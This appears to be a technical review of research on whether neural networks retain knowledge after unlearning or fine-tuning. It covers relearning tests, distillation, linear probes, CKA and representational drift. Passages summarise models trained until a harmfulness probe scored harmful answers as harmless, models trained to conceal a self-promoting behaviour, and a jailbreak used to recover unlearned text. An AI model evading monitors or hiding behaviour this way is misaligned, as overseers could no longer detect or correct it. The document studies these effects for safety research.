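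Representation similarity separated the two kinds of early experience much less clearly than the relearning test did. Plantinga and colleagues compared how the models internally arranged 500 German recordings. On their scale, 0 percent is the similarity between a French-only and a German-only model, and 100 percent is the similarity between two models trained on the same language. In the first four layers, the models with early German stabilized at 8.3 percent similarity to German-only models, and the English-to-French models at 6.3 percent. The intervals, 2.9 to 13.7 percent and 2.4 to 10.2 percent, overlap widely, so the similarity scores alone don't establish that the remaining structure came from German.

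More early training did not always leave a stronger trace. On average, similarity was highest after 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and slightly lower after 8,400, although models that switched from English to French were an exception.

To test whether the early layers cause the faster relearning, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between models with early exposure and models without it. They briefly trained the connections around the exchanged layers so the layers would fit their new models, then repeated the relearning test. Exchanging the first four layers reduced the advantage most. Plantinga and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but elsewhere that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it. The weaker claim is safer, because if the early layers caused the whole advantage, exchanging them should have transferred it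 to the other model, and they describe only a smaller gap.

The exchange is still stronger evidence than the probes, because a probe can detect information that plays no part in relearning. It also helps identify what the models retained. The early layers process basic features of sound, so the savings seem to come mainly from an encoder already adapted to German speech and much less from stored German words.

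### The same behavior with different weights

A more direct way to deal with differences in present behavior is to remove them by training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. The teacher had learned only English, and the first student was a small language model that had already learned English and Korean. This student trained on texts in both languages until its predictions almost matched the teacher's, including the teacher's poor predictions of Korean. A second student learned from the same teacher in the same way but started with random weights.

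All three models now behaved almost alike, but the formerly bilingual student learned Korean much faster than the teacher, while the student with random starting weights took about as long as the teacher. The same happened with arithmetic, where the first student had originally learned all four operations and the teacher only addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues retrained each model for 500 steps at ten learning rates, because a single rate might suit one model better than another. The formerly capable student was faster at every rate.

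This is the clearest evidence that models with nearly the same behavior can differ in what they have retained. Both students had the same design, teacher and distillation texts, and both processed Korean text during distillation, so exposure to the script does not explain the difference. The students differed in their starting weights, which in the first student's case reflected its earlier training.

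The experiment shows less clearly what the first student retained. That student had trained on two billion tokens, or pieces of text, before distillation began, so some of its speed may have come from a general ability to learn languages. Training both students on a third language would show how much, since an advantage there could not come from remembered Korean. In Plantinga and colleagues' speech models, general learning ability contributed little, but those models had a different design and task.

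### What distillation into a new network changed

The result for the student with random starting weights suggests a way to make unlearning last. If a model's outputs no longer reveal a capability, a new network that learns only from those outputs should not acquire it. Lee and colleagues tested this with three ordinary unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions about the unwanted material as uncertain as possible. They then used each unlearned model as the teacher for a new network of the same size.

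The student networks relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than their teachers, and some were almost as slow as models trained from scratch without it. Distillation worked less well with RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher answered only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems correctly and still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the MaxEnt teacher. Distillation can remove only what no longer appears in the teacher's outputs, so its success depends on how well the first unlearning worked.

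Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the old weights only partly. They started the student with the weights

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N for random weights, α for the strength of the change and β for the amount of random noise. With α at 0, the student is the unlearned model itself. With both α and β at 1, it starts from random weights. In between, the procedure shrinks the old weights and adds noise, and distillation then repairs the damage.

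Students with a larger α relearned the unwanted material more slowly, but repairing them took more computation. At the strongest setting, students resisted relearning as well as models trained without the material, and producing them took 60 to 80 percent as much computation. This fits the idea that relearning savings depend on how much of the old weights survives. However, students with a larger α also had more training afterward, so the results don't isolate the effect of the surviving weights.

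The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test, which used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, and questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks. The distilled models again relearned more slowly, but they scored 4.88 percent lower on average on a general exam, and some other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

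Researchers who lack a never-taught control could distill the model they want to test into a new network and compare how quickly the two relearn the material. The copy would match the original's present behavior without inheriting its weights. If the original relearned faster, the difference would have to come from something in its weights that distillation did not transfer, though that might be a general skill rather than knowledge of the material. Distilling a large model well enough could take nearly as much compute as training a control.

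### Facts that a model half knows

To use a never-taught model as a control, researchers need to know what it has already learned. They can be fairly sure when the facts or languages are invented, but pretraining covers so much text that a model may partly know facts it usually gets wrong. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how much such knowledge speeds up learning.

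Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, for the identifying codes of 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalog of medical signs and symptoms. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. The model got 2.8 percent right when it always gave its most probable answer. The researchers then drew 50 random answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of that term if at least one answer was correct.

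During 20 epochs of fine-tuning on all 800 codes, the model learned terms with latent knowledge after 2.9 epochs on average and the others after 11.4. Treating the second group as the never-taught control for the first would give a savings score of 75 percent. However, nobody had taught the model these codes and then made it forget them. The codes had presumably appeared in its pretraining data often enough for it to learn them, but too weakly to answer reliably.

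The model also learned terms faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. It took 1.0 epoch on average if at least 10 percent of the random answers had been correct, and 3.4 epochs if fewer had been. Terms that are common in medical databases were also easier to learn, but after adjustment for how common the terms and codes were, the model still learned terms with latent knowledge about 2.7 times as fast, averaged over the training period. This was not a controlled experiment, so those terms may also have been easier in ways that the adjustment did not cover.

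Zhou's design largely avoids this problem because each fact appeared in all three histories. Excluding facts whose answers the model already ranked first can leave weak leanings toward the right answer, but any such leaning was the same in each history. If researchers instead compare lost facts with different, supposedly new ones, and the model half knows some of the new ones, the control will learn too quickly and the savings will look too small.

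Half-known facts can also affect held-out tests. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 codes from another catalog, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 other codes that it had previously answered wrongly. It answered 22 of them (5.8 percent) correctly at some point during training, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. In a held-out test after unlearning, such answers could look like recovered knowledge, even though the model's most probable answers had been wrong before unlearning too. Sampling many answers from the original model before unlearning would identify at least some of these half-known facts.

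## Probes and representation similarity across checkpoints

Relearning tests detect hidden knowledge by bringing it back into a model's behavior. This requires further training, which may add some of the knowledge the test detects. Probes and similarity scores avoid this problem because they can be applied to a checkpoint without training it further. They also need little enough compute to be run on many checkpoints from the same training run. But their results are harder to interpret, because training can rearrange a model's activations without changing the model's knowledge.

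### How a linear probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They would fit a probe in four steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on every statement and record its activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations for most of the statements.
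4. Test the classifier on the remaining statements.

The classifier calculates a score

z = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b. A positive score counts as "true". Fitting adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as well as possible, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

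If the activations are coordinates in a space, w is a direction in that space, and the score depends on how far along w a statement's activations lie. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from activations that encode only the words of the statement.

A common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

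### Fixed and refitted probes

After more training, researchers can apply the old probe to the new checkpoint or fit a new probe to it. These methods can give different results, as a model with only two activations illustrates. At first, true statements produce the activations (2, 0) and false ones produce (−2, 0). The old probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its output depends only on the first activation.

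| Change during further training | True statements | False statements | Fixed probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | Works | Works |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | Fails | Works |
| Shift | (−3, 0) | (−7, 0) | Calls every statement false | Works |
| Loss of the information | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fails | Fails |
| Loss of linear readability | (2, 0) or (−2, 0) | (0, 2) or (0, −2) | Fails | Fails |

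When the fixed probe fails and the refitted one works, the information has moved. When both fail, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that a linear probe can't detect, as in the last row. No straight line separates the true statements from the false ones there, but a simple rule does: a statement is true if its first activation is farther from zero than its second.

The shift is a milder failure. The fixed probe classifies every statement as false, so it is right only half the time, but true statements still score higher than false ones, so the AUROC is still 1. Changing the constant b would repair the probe without changing its direction. Accuracy can therefore suggest that a fixed probe has failed when AUROC suggests that it still works.

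Measuring forgetting with refitted probes goes back to Davari and colleagues (2022), who studied image classifiers that learn several tasks in turn. They fitted the best linear classifier for an old task before and after the network learned a new one, and called the drop in accuracy "representation forgetting". The drop was often small, even in networks trained without protection against forgetting.

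Unlike a fixed probe, a refitted probe learns from the labels again, so it may pick up a different feature that happens to predict them. If most of the true statements are about geography and most of the false ones are about medicine, a new probe can succeed by detecting the topic, even if the model no longer distinguishes true from false. Fitting the same kind of probe to a control model that was never taught the material, as Plantinga and colleagues did with their speech models, shows how much of the probe's success depends on the earlier training.

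### Information that moves during training

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to a model that was still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Probes also failed to transfer between models trained from different random seeds, in all six pairs.

The information was still there. Dingeto ran the old and new checkpoints on the same texts and fitted an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a matrix and adds a constant, to turn them back into the old ones:

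h(old) ≈ A · h(new) + c

After this translation, the old probes worked as well as they had originally in all nine cases. Fitting the map requires no labels, so unlike refitting a probe, it can't select whatever feature best predicts true and false. A map restricted to rotations recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

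Dingeto experimented mostly on very small models but cites concurrent work by Duan that found the same decay and repair in models with two billion and seven billion weights.

A second experiment by Dingeto had the opposite result. It used a system in which one network describes a model's activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Dingeto trained the original model to bring its activations closer to the reconstructions. Afterward, probes could no longer recover facts they had recovered before, even when refitted, although the model predicted text as well as ever. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. It could still have been present in a form that linear probes can't read, but refitted probes would have recovered it after a simple rotation or shift.

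*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes more extreme movement. The researchers fitted a probe that distinguished harmful from harmless answers, then trained two language models so that their answers would score as harmless. When they kept the probe fixed, the models' answers soon scored as harmless but were still harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, as in the third row of the table.

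Probes refitted to these models still separated the two kinds of answer well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. In other runs, the researchers updated the probe after every training step, and its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees in at most 50 steps. Refitted probes again did about as well as on the original models. The training was designed to push activations away from the probe, so these results don't show how far information moves in ordinary fine-tuning. They do show that a probe's direction can change almost completely while the two kinds of answer remain distinguishable.

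In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured a similar change without any training against probes. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, with a public version trained with reinforcement learning on math problems. In this kind of training, the model produces answers and the successful ones are made more likely. The test set contained 200 math problems and 200 factual questions.

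In both versions of the model, a probe separated math problems from factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine between the old and new probe directions averaged only 0.445 across the layers. A simpler estimate of the direction, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question, gave 0.453. Both cosines correspond to an angle of about 63 degrees.

The old probe can still work at an angle that large if the two classes are far enough apart. Suppose the activations vary equally in every direction, and the average math problem and factual question are 10 standard deviations apart along the new direction. Along the old one they are still 4.5 apart, which is enough for almost perfect classification. If they were only 2 standard deviations apart along the new direction, the same rotation would reduce the probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74.

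The distinction Nabi tested was obvious from the wording. A classifier that used only word frequencies, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.99, so the perfect score after reinforcement learning may show little more than that the model still encoded which words the question contained. Nabi also did not train the second version, so the two versions may differ in more than the reinforcement learning. There is good evidence that directions can turn this far between these two models, but one pair is little evidence of how often they do.

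### Belief probes on models trained with false documents

A fixed probe is more useful when researchers have other evidence of what the model believes. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents describing an AI system with an unusual behavior, such as promoting itself, and then trained them to conceal this behavior. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, and as a side effect the models began to treat other invented things as real. The probability Qwen3-14B assigned to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3 percent before training to 53 percent afterward.

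Nutter and colleagues compared two ways of adding this training. The usual way trains the finished assistant directly. Grafting trains the earlier base model, which had only been pretrained, and adds the resulting weight changes to the assistant. They fitted probes for true and false statements on the unmodified assistant, kept the probes fixed, and tested whether these could still separate real from fictional things. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four behaviors.

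| Model | Before training | Training | After the documents | After concealment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | Direct | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | Grafted | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | Direct | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | Grafted | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The fixed probes can't show whether Qwen's activations for real and fictional things had moved or become more alike. The model's answers suggest that at least part of the decline in the probes' performance came from a change in belief. Before training, the probability it gave that a thing was real was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for fictional ones. This gap fell to 31 points after direct training and to 70 after grafting. Direct training, which changed the answers more, also lowered the probes' performance more.

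But the probes partly recovered after the concealment training, which was not meant to teach the model what is real. This recovery would be hard to explain if the documents had erased the distinction.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the gap in the answers fell from 78 to 23 points after direct training, while the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.02. The gap between the probe scores for real and made-up things also shrank, from 29 points to 11. AUROC can stay high when this gap shrinks because it depends only on the order of the scores. The comparison is not exact, because the 11-point figure leaves out well-known fictional things. Still, the results suggest that Nutter and colleagues' training changed what Llama said about made-up things more than it changed the model's internal ranking of real and fictional ones.

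### Information that a model holds but does not use

A successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Dingeto studied models trained with an additional objective that kept chosen facts readable by a linear probe. The probes read the facts reliably, but replacing the activations that contained them hardly changed the models' behavior.

The harmfulness probes have a related limitation. After training, one of the models answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" of a dish. A newly fitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest, even though the recipe was harmless. Much of the evidence that probes could still detect harmfulness comes from how models process existing answers in a dataset. This evidence shows that the models still recognize harmful text, not that they are inclined to produce it.

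Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this gap between information and its use in six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. In one task, the models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

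For negated statements, by contrast, probes could distinguish true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training largely corrected the problem, so the better answers did not show that the models had learned the information during post-training.

Laubrock exchanged activations between checkpoints to locate the change. A language model processes a prompt in order, so its activations at the words of a text can't depend on a question that comes later. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, exchanging activations at positions after the text transferred the change in the authorship answers from the middle layers onward. Exchanging activations at the text did not, although in one of the models these activations contributed in earlier layers.

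In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. This improved the models' answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed their answers about chat messages, while what probes could read at the positions of the text changed little. A probe there could therefore give the same result before and after a large change in behavior. Also probing after the question, and swapping activations to test their effects, would better indicate how the model uses the information.

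### Comparing whole representations

Probes can find only information that researchers already know to look for and can label. Representation similarity, which needs no labels, compares how two checkpoints arrange the same inputs and gives one score per layer.

One method is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment). Researchers run both checkpoints on the same N inputs and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. They subtract each column's average, then calculate

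K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ

Each of these is an N-by-N table of how strongly the activations for every pair of inputs resemble each other. The score is

CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √(tr(K_X²) × tr(K_Y²))

The numerator multiplies each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the two tables are the same apart from an overall scaling factor.

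Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, uses the same idea. Researchers measure how far apart each pair of inputs is in each model, then correlate the two lists of distances. With 500 inputs, each list contains 124,750 distances.

Rotation doesn't affect either method. Rotating all the activations in Y changes neither the distances between inputs nor K_Y, so CKA between the old and new activations is exactly 1. A fixed probe could fall to chance after the same rotation, as in the second row of the probe table. A uniform shift doesn't affect the scores either, because it doesn't change distances and CKA subtracts the averages. Dingeto's checkpoints, whose activations had also been stretched or skewed, should have a CKA somewhat below 1.

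### How a small change can escape notice

Suppose a checkpoint's activations vary along 100 directions that are equally strong and uncorrelated. Further training replaces one of them with a new direction, uncorrelated with all 100, and leaves the other 99 alone. If each direction contributes 1 to the sums, the calculation is

CKA = 99 / √(100 × 100) = 0.99

A probe that read the replaced direction would fail completely, and refitting it would not help unless the same information was also encoded elsewhere. But a researcher who saw only the CKA score would probably conclude that nothing important had changed. Representational similarity analysis would also miss the change. If the directions vary independently, the squared distances between inputs at one checkpoint have a correlation of about 0.99 with those at the other.

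A weaker direction is even easier to miss. If the replaced direction has a tenth of the variance of each of the others, CKA is 0.9999. A feature that encodes a goal may be this weak in ordinary text, since it would vary only between inputs for which the goal matters. The goal could then change from paperclips to staples with almost no effect on CKA.

The score can also hide very large changes. If one direction has 100 times the variance of each of the other 99, replacing all 99 weaker directions gives

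CKA = 10,000 / 10,099 = 0.99

The score is the same as when a single direction changed, even though almost everything else about the arrangement is now different. Similarity scores are therefore better at detecting broad changes than at confirming that particular information has survived. Inputs that vary mainly in the feature of interest would make the scores more sensitive to it, but researchers need some idea of what the feature is to choose such inputs.

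### Separating reversible from irreversible forgetting

Broad changes do matter for relearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used several representation measures to distinguish models that could recover after unlearning from models that could not. In their main experiments, they trained Yi-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights, to unlearn arXiv abstracts and computer code, in either a single request or up to 100 successive ones. They then retrained the model on the unwanted texts.

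The results were sorted by whether forgetting was reversible and whether it was catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if retraining almost restores the original accuracy on the unwanted texts, and catastrophic if unlearning also destroys accuracy on texts the model should keep. Developers want irreversible forgetting without this damage.

Besides CKA, Xu and colleagues used the squared sensitivities to weight changes that Ataee and Triantafillou also used, and measures based on principal component analysis. This analysis finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation. One measure, PCA similarity, is the cosine between the leading directions before and after unlearning. Another, the mean PCA distance, is

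(1/L) × Σ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)

where L is the number of layers, and aᵢ and bᵢ are how far the average activation in layer i has moved along the original model's two leading directions.

After a single unlearning request, CKA stayed near 1 in every layer, and retraining typically restored most of the lost accuracy. After 100 requests, the outcome depended on the learning rate. The table gives accuracy on the unwanted texts for models unlearned with gradient ascent. The original accuracy was 78.9 percent.

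| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0 | 31.7 | 78.2 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 133.2 | 2.1 |

The last two models were equally useless after unlearning, but only one recovered when retrained. The PCA distance distinguished them before any retraining. CKA gave similar results, recovering after retraining in the milder runs but staying low at the highest learning rate.

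Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the changes occur and how large they are. A small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving earlier layers intact. For example, adding a large constant to the score of one word would make the model answer every question with that word, even though it processed the question as before. When larger changes are spread over many layers, they compound one another, and brief retraining can't undo them.

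However, the model that did not recover had lost more than the unwanted texts. It also scored about 2 percent on the texts it was supposed to keep and 0 on a set of school math problems. The measures separated temporary from permanent breakdown, which is different from separating suppressed from erased knowledge.

### Where prompting failed and retraining worked

The model in the third row of the table shows why it is risky to rely on weaker tests. Before retraining it, Xu and colleagues tried to recover the unwanted texts in other ways. Storing the weights at lower precision gave an accuracy of 0.00 percent, and including five of the unwanted examples in the prompt gave 0.01 percent. Rewording the input gave 0.03 percent, as did adding a standard jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Retraining brought accuracy back to 78.21 percent, compared with 78.90 percent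 originally.

Anyone who tried only the first four methods would have concluded that the model had lost everything. But the retraining used the unwanted texts themselves, so the 78.21 percent alone does not prove that the model had retained them. A separate comparison with other retraining texts is more informative. The table gives the accuracy on the unwanted texts and the amount of retraining text as a percentage of the unwanted texts' total size.

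| Amount of retraining text | Unwanted texts | Texts to be kept | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60 | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100 | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

Retraining on a tenth of the unwanted texts restored 67 percent accuracy, so most of the improvement must have been on the other nine tenths. Retraining on the same amount of other text had almost no effect. As in Hinton and Plaut's networks, retraining on some of the material involved in the damage may have been the most direct way to reverse the damage to the rest.

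With enough retraining, even unrelated texts restored 66 percent. They can't have taught the model the unwanted texts, so something useful must have survived unlearning. But it may not have been a memory of the unwanted texts. Unlearning had also destroyed the model's accuracy on other material, so much of the recovery may have been the return of its general ability with language and code. A control model that was never taught the unwanted texts, but was damaged and repaired in the same way, would show how much accuracy on them comes from that general ability.

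In several experiments, including those in the first two rows of the earlier table, retraining raised accuracy above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have reorganized the model's representations in a helpful way. A simpler explanation is that the model had been trained further on the texts used to test it.

### Limits of the PCA distance

The PCA distance has no natural scale, because it depends on how large a model's activations are. An unlearned Yi-6B model with a distance of 31.7 recovered almost completely. A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model unlearned by the same method had a distance of 33.9 and recovered to only 0.2 percent.

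Even within one model, the distance did not always predict how well retraining worked across unlearning methods. Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered to 77.2 percent after gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56. Negative preference optimization, a related method that penalizes the model for reproducing unwanted text, produced a distance of only 1.26 at a higher learning rate, but retraining restored just 43.6 percent. The distance covers only two directions in each layer, so the second method may have done most of its damage along other directions.

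The amount of recovery also depends on the retraining texts. Xu and colleagues sought irreversible forgetting without general damage, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. It reduced accuracy on the unwanted texts from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, and on the texts to be kept from 65.5 to 55.9 percent. Retraining on some of the texts to be kept then raised accuracy on the unwanted ones to only 46.9 percent. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is important because the retraining included none of the unwanted texts. The model's PCA distance was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of the gradient-ascent model that recovered fully when retrained on the unwanted texts.

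## What happens to unused knowledge during long fine-tuning

Unlike unlearning, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target particular knowledge, but it usually covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may go thousands of steps without using much of what it knows. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this unused knowledge by tracking behavior, internal representations and relearning in the same networks. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the unused behavior. The representations behind it lasted much longer, then decayed through representational drift, a gradual change in internal representations during continued training that can occur whether or not behavior changes.

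### An artificial grammar

Luo and colleagues trained their networks on an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, so that they would know exactly which knowledge went unused. Every sequence starts from one symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 symbols. The network sees only these 16, which are its tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, each with six rules at each level, so A might become "K F" in one sequence and "C B" in another. These pairs are synonyms because both stand for A. No pair stands for two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the root.

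The grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences. Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million weights on 128 million of them, and it learned the rules from the bottom level up. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level, which left about one in 33,000 of the original sequences possible. The fine-tuning data used only the remaining rules, and the training added no penalty for using a deleted rule. Fine-tuning lasted up to 10 million steps, ten times as long as pretraining.

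To measure behavior, the researchers had each checkpoint generate 8,192 sequences, identified the rules it had used, and calculated what share of them were deleted rules. Before fine-tuning, this share was about one half.

To measure representations, they tested whether the network still treated a deleted rule as a synonym of the kept ones. They took a sequence made with kept rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, such as "C B" for "K F". They then compared the activations for the two versions, h and h′, at the position where the network predicts the last token. After putting all the activations on a common scale, they calculated

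q = average of (h · h′) / d

where d is the number of activations, here 512. A value near 1 means that the replacement made almost no difference. As a reference, they also replaced a pair with one that stands for a different symbol. If q falls toward this reference, the network no longer treats the deleted pair as another way of writing A. Both versions go through the same checkpoint, so q stays near 1 if the whole representation rotates without separating the synonyms.

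They also fitted a new probe at each checkpoint to identify symbols from the activations. The probe was fitted only on kept rules and tested on deleted ones, so it couldn't learn the deleted rules from the labels. A fall in q or in the probe's accuracy shows that the network no longer represents deleted rules in the same way as kept ones, though some information about the deleted rules might still survive in another form.

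### Fast suppression and slow loss

The use of deleted rules fell from one half to near zero at every level, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. Their representations stayed intact, and q began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. q fell at about the same time for the three levels tested, although the network had learned the levels one after another.

The time needed to suppress a level's rules was roughly proportional to

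k^(ℓ/2)

where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three rules kept, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, and the root's rules take about 5.2 times as long as the lowest ones. In pretraining, each level above the second had needed about six times as much data as the one below.

Luo and colleagues attribute the order in which rules are suppressed to the strength of the training signal. Many combinations of lower-level rules lie between a high-level rule and the tokens, so deleting the high-level rule changes the probability of any single token only slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning is less sensitive to a rule's level than pretraining is because fine-tuning reuses existing representations instead of building them. Their derivation covers only the first fine-tuning step, with fixed representations. A simplified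 linear version of the network matched the real network's timing only at the lowest level, so it is still unclear why the formula also fits the higher levels.

The network also continued to use the deleted rules when it read a sequence. In one test, the earlier tokens followed deleted rules but the last token followed kept ones. The network's error on the last token stayed close to the lowest possible value long after it had stopped generating deleted rules, and rose when q fell. Unlike the probe, this test shows that the network used the knowledge it had retained.

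Prompting didn't bring back the suppressed rules, just as it had failed with Xu and colleagues' unlearned model. Given the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, the network wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules. The second half usually still fitted the first, so the network was evidently still using the deleted rules to read the prompt. Much later in fine-tuning, many more second halves didn't fit, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

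### Relearning before and after the drift

To test relearning, Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar with a fresh optimizer. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45 percent of the rules used at a level. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from random weights.

Between the suppression and the slow change in representations, the fine-tuned network relearned the deleted rules at levels 2, 3 and 4 faster than the new network learned them, with the largest advantage at the higher levels. Starting from the latest checkpoint, it relearned the rules at levels 2 and 3 more slowly than the new network, and only the root's rules faster. Luo and colleagues describe the advantage as lost after the slow change, which is accurate for levels 2 and 3 but not for the root.

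From every checkpoint, the fine-tuned network relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a new network learned them, so its savings score was negative. A new network learns these rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression.

These times come from a single seed. The comparison also favors the fine-tuned network, which retains half of the rules at every level, while the new network starts with none. The kept rules may therefore account for part of the early advantage. A control network pretrained only on those rules would measure how much. The latest checkpoint provides a partial check. It retained the kept rules but was slower than the new network at levels 2 and 3, so those rules alone were evidently not enough to ensure fast relearning.

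Slow relearning isn't proof of erasure either. Relearning times began to rise while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. During that period, fine-tuning kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules, so retraining had more suppression to reverse. If the probability of a deleted rule falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its log-odds go from −6.9 to −13.8 nats, even if the representation is unchanged. A savings score can therefore fall between checkpoints without any loss of knowledge. Measuring the representations at the same checkpoints helps show when this has happened.

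### Steady pushes and random steps

Luo and colleagues attribute the long delay to the difference between steady and random changes in the weights. They used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, η, at every step, whether the gradient is large or small.

If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves by about ηt in t steps of size η. If the direction varies at random, most of the steps cancel. The average squared displacement is then η²t, because each step contributes η² and the products of different steps average to zero, so the typical displacement is η√t. The table gives the number of steps a weight takes to move by 0.01.

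| Learning rate η | Steady push, 0.01/η | Random updates, (0.01/η)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00003 | about 333 | about 111,000 |

If a steady push suppresses the deleted rules and random updates erode their representations, the two processes should respond differently to the learning rate. Reducing the learning rate to 30 percent of its original value makes the steady movement 3.3 times slower and the random movement 11 times slower.

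Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against ηt, while those for q, the probe's accuracy and the later part of the weights' distance from their pretrained values coincided when plotted against η²t. That distance eventually grew roughly in proportion to √t. The difference in scaling is good evidence that different processes cause the suppression and the loss of representations.

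The slow loss could still have come from continued suppression, since ordinary training keeps lowering the probability of tokens that no longer occur. In another test, Luo and colleagues removed this average push by changing the training objective to ignore a wrong token once its score was more than 8 nats below the highest one, which makes it less than about one three-thousandth as likely. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but q and the probe's accuracy declined as before, so ever deeper suppression was not the cause. Repeating the relearning test on these networks would be useful, because slower relearning at late checkpoints would be better evidence of lost knowledge.

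They also changed the drift directly. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, moves the weights a little toward zero at each step, and a similar rule can pull them toward their pretrained values:

weight decay: θ ← θ − ηλθ

pull toward the original weights: θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the pretrained weights, and λ is the strength of the effect. Either rule alone would bring the weights close to its target in about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps when η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1.

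Neither weight decay nor a pull toward the original weights changed the initial suppression, which had ended much earlier. Weight decay made the network lose its representations of the deleted rules sooner if the decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), was shorter than the time random drift would have taken to erase them. A weak pull toward the original weights delayed the loss, and a strong one kept the probe's accuracy close to 1 for the whole run. Even under the strongest pull, the network rarely used the deleted rules.

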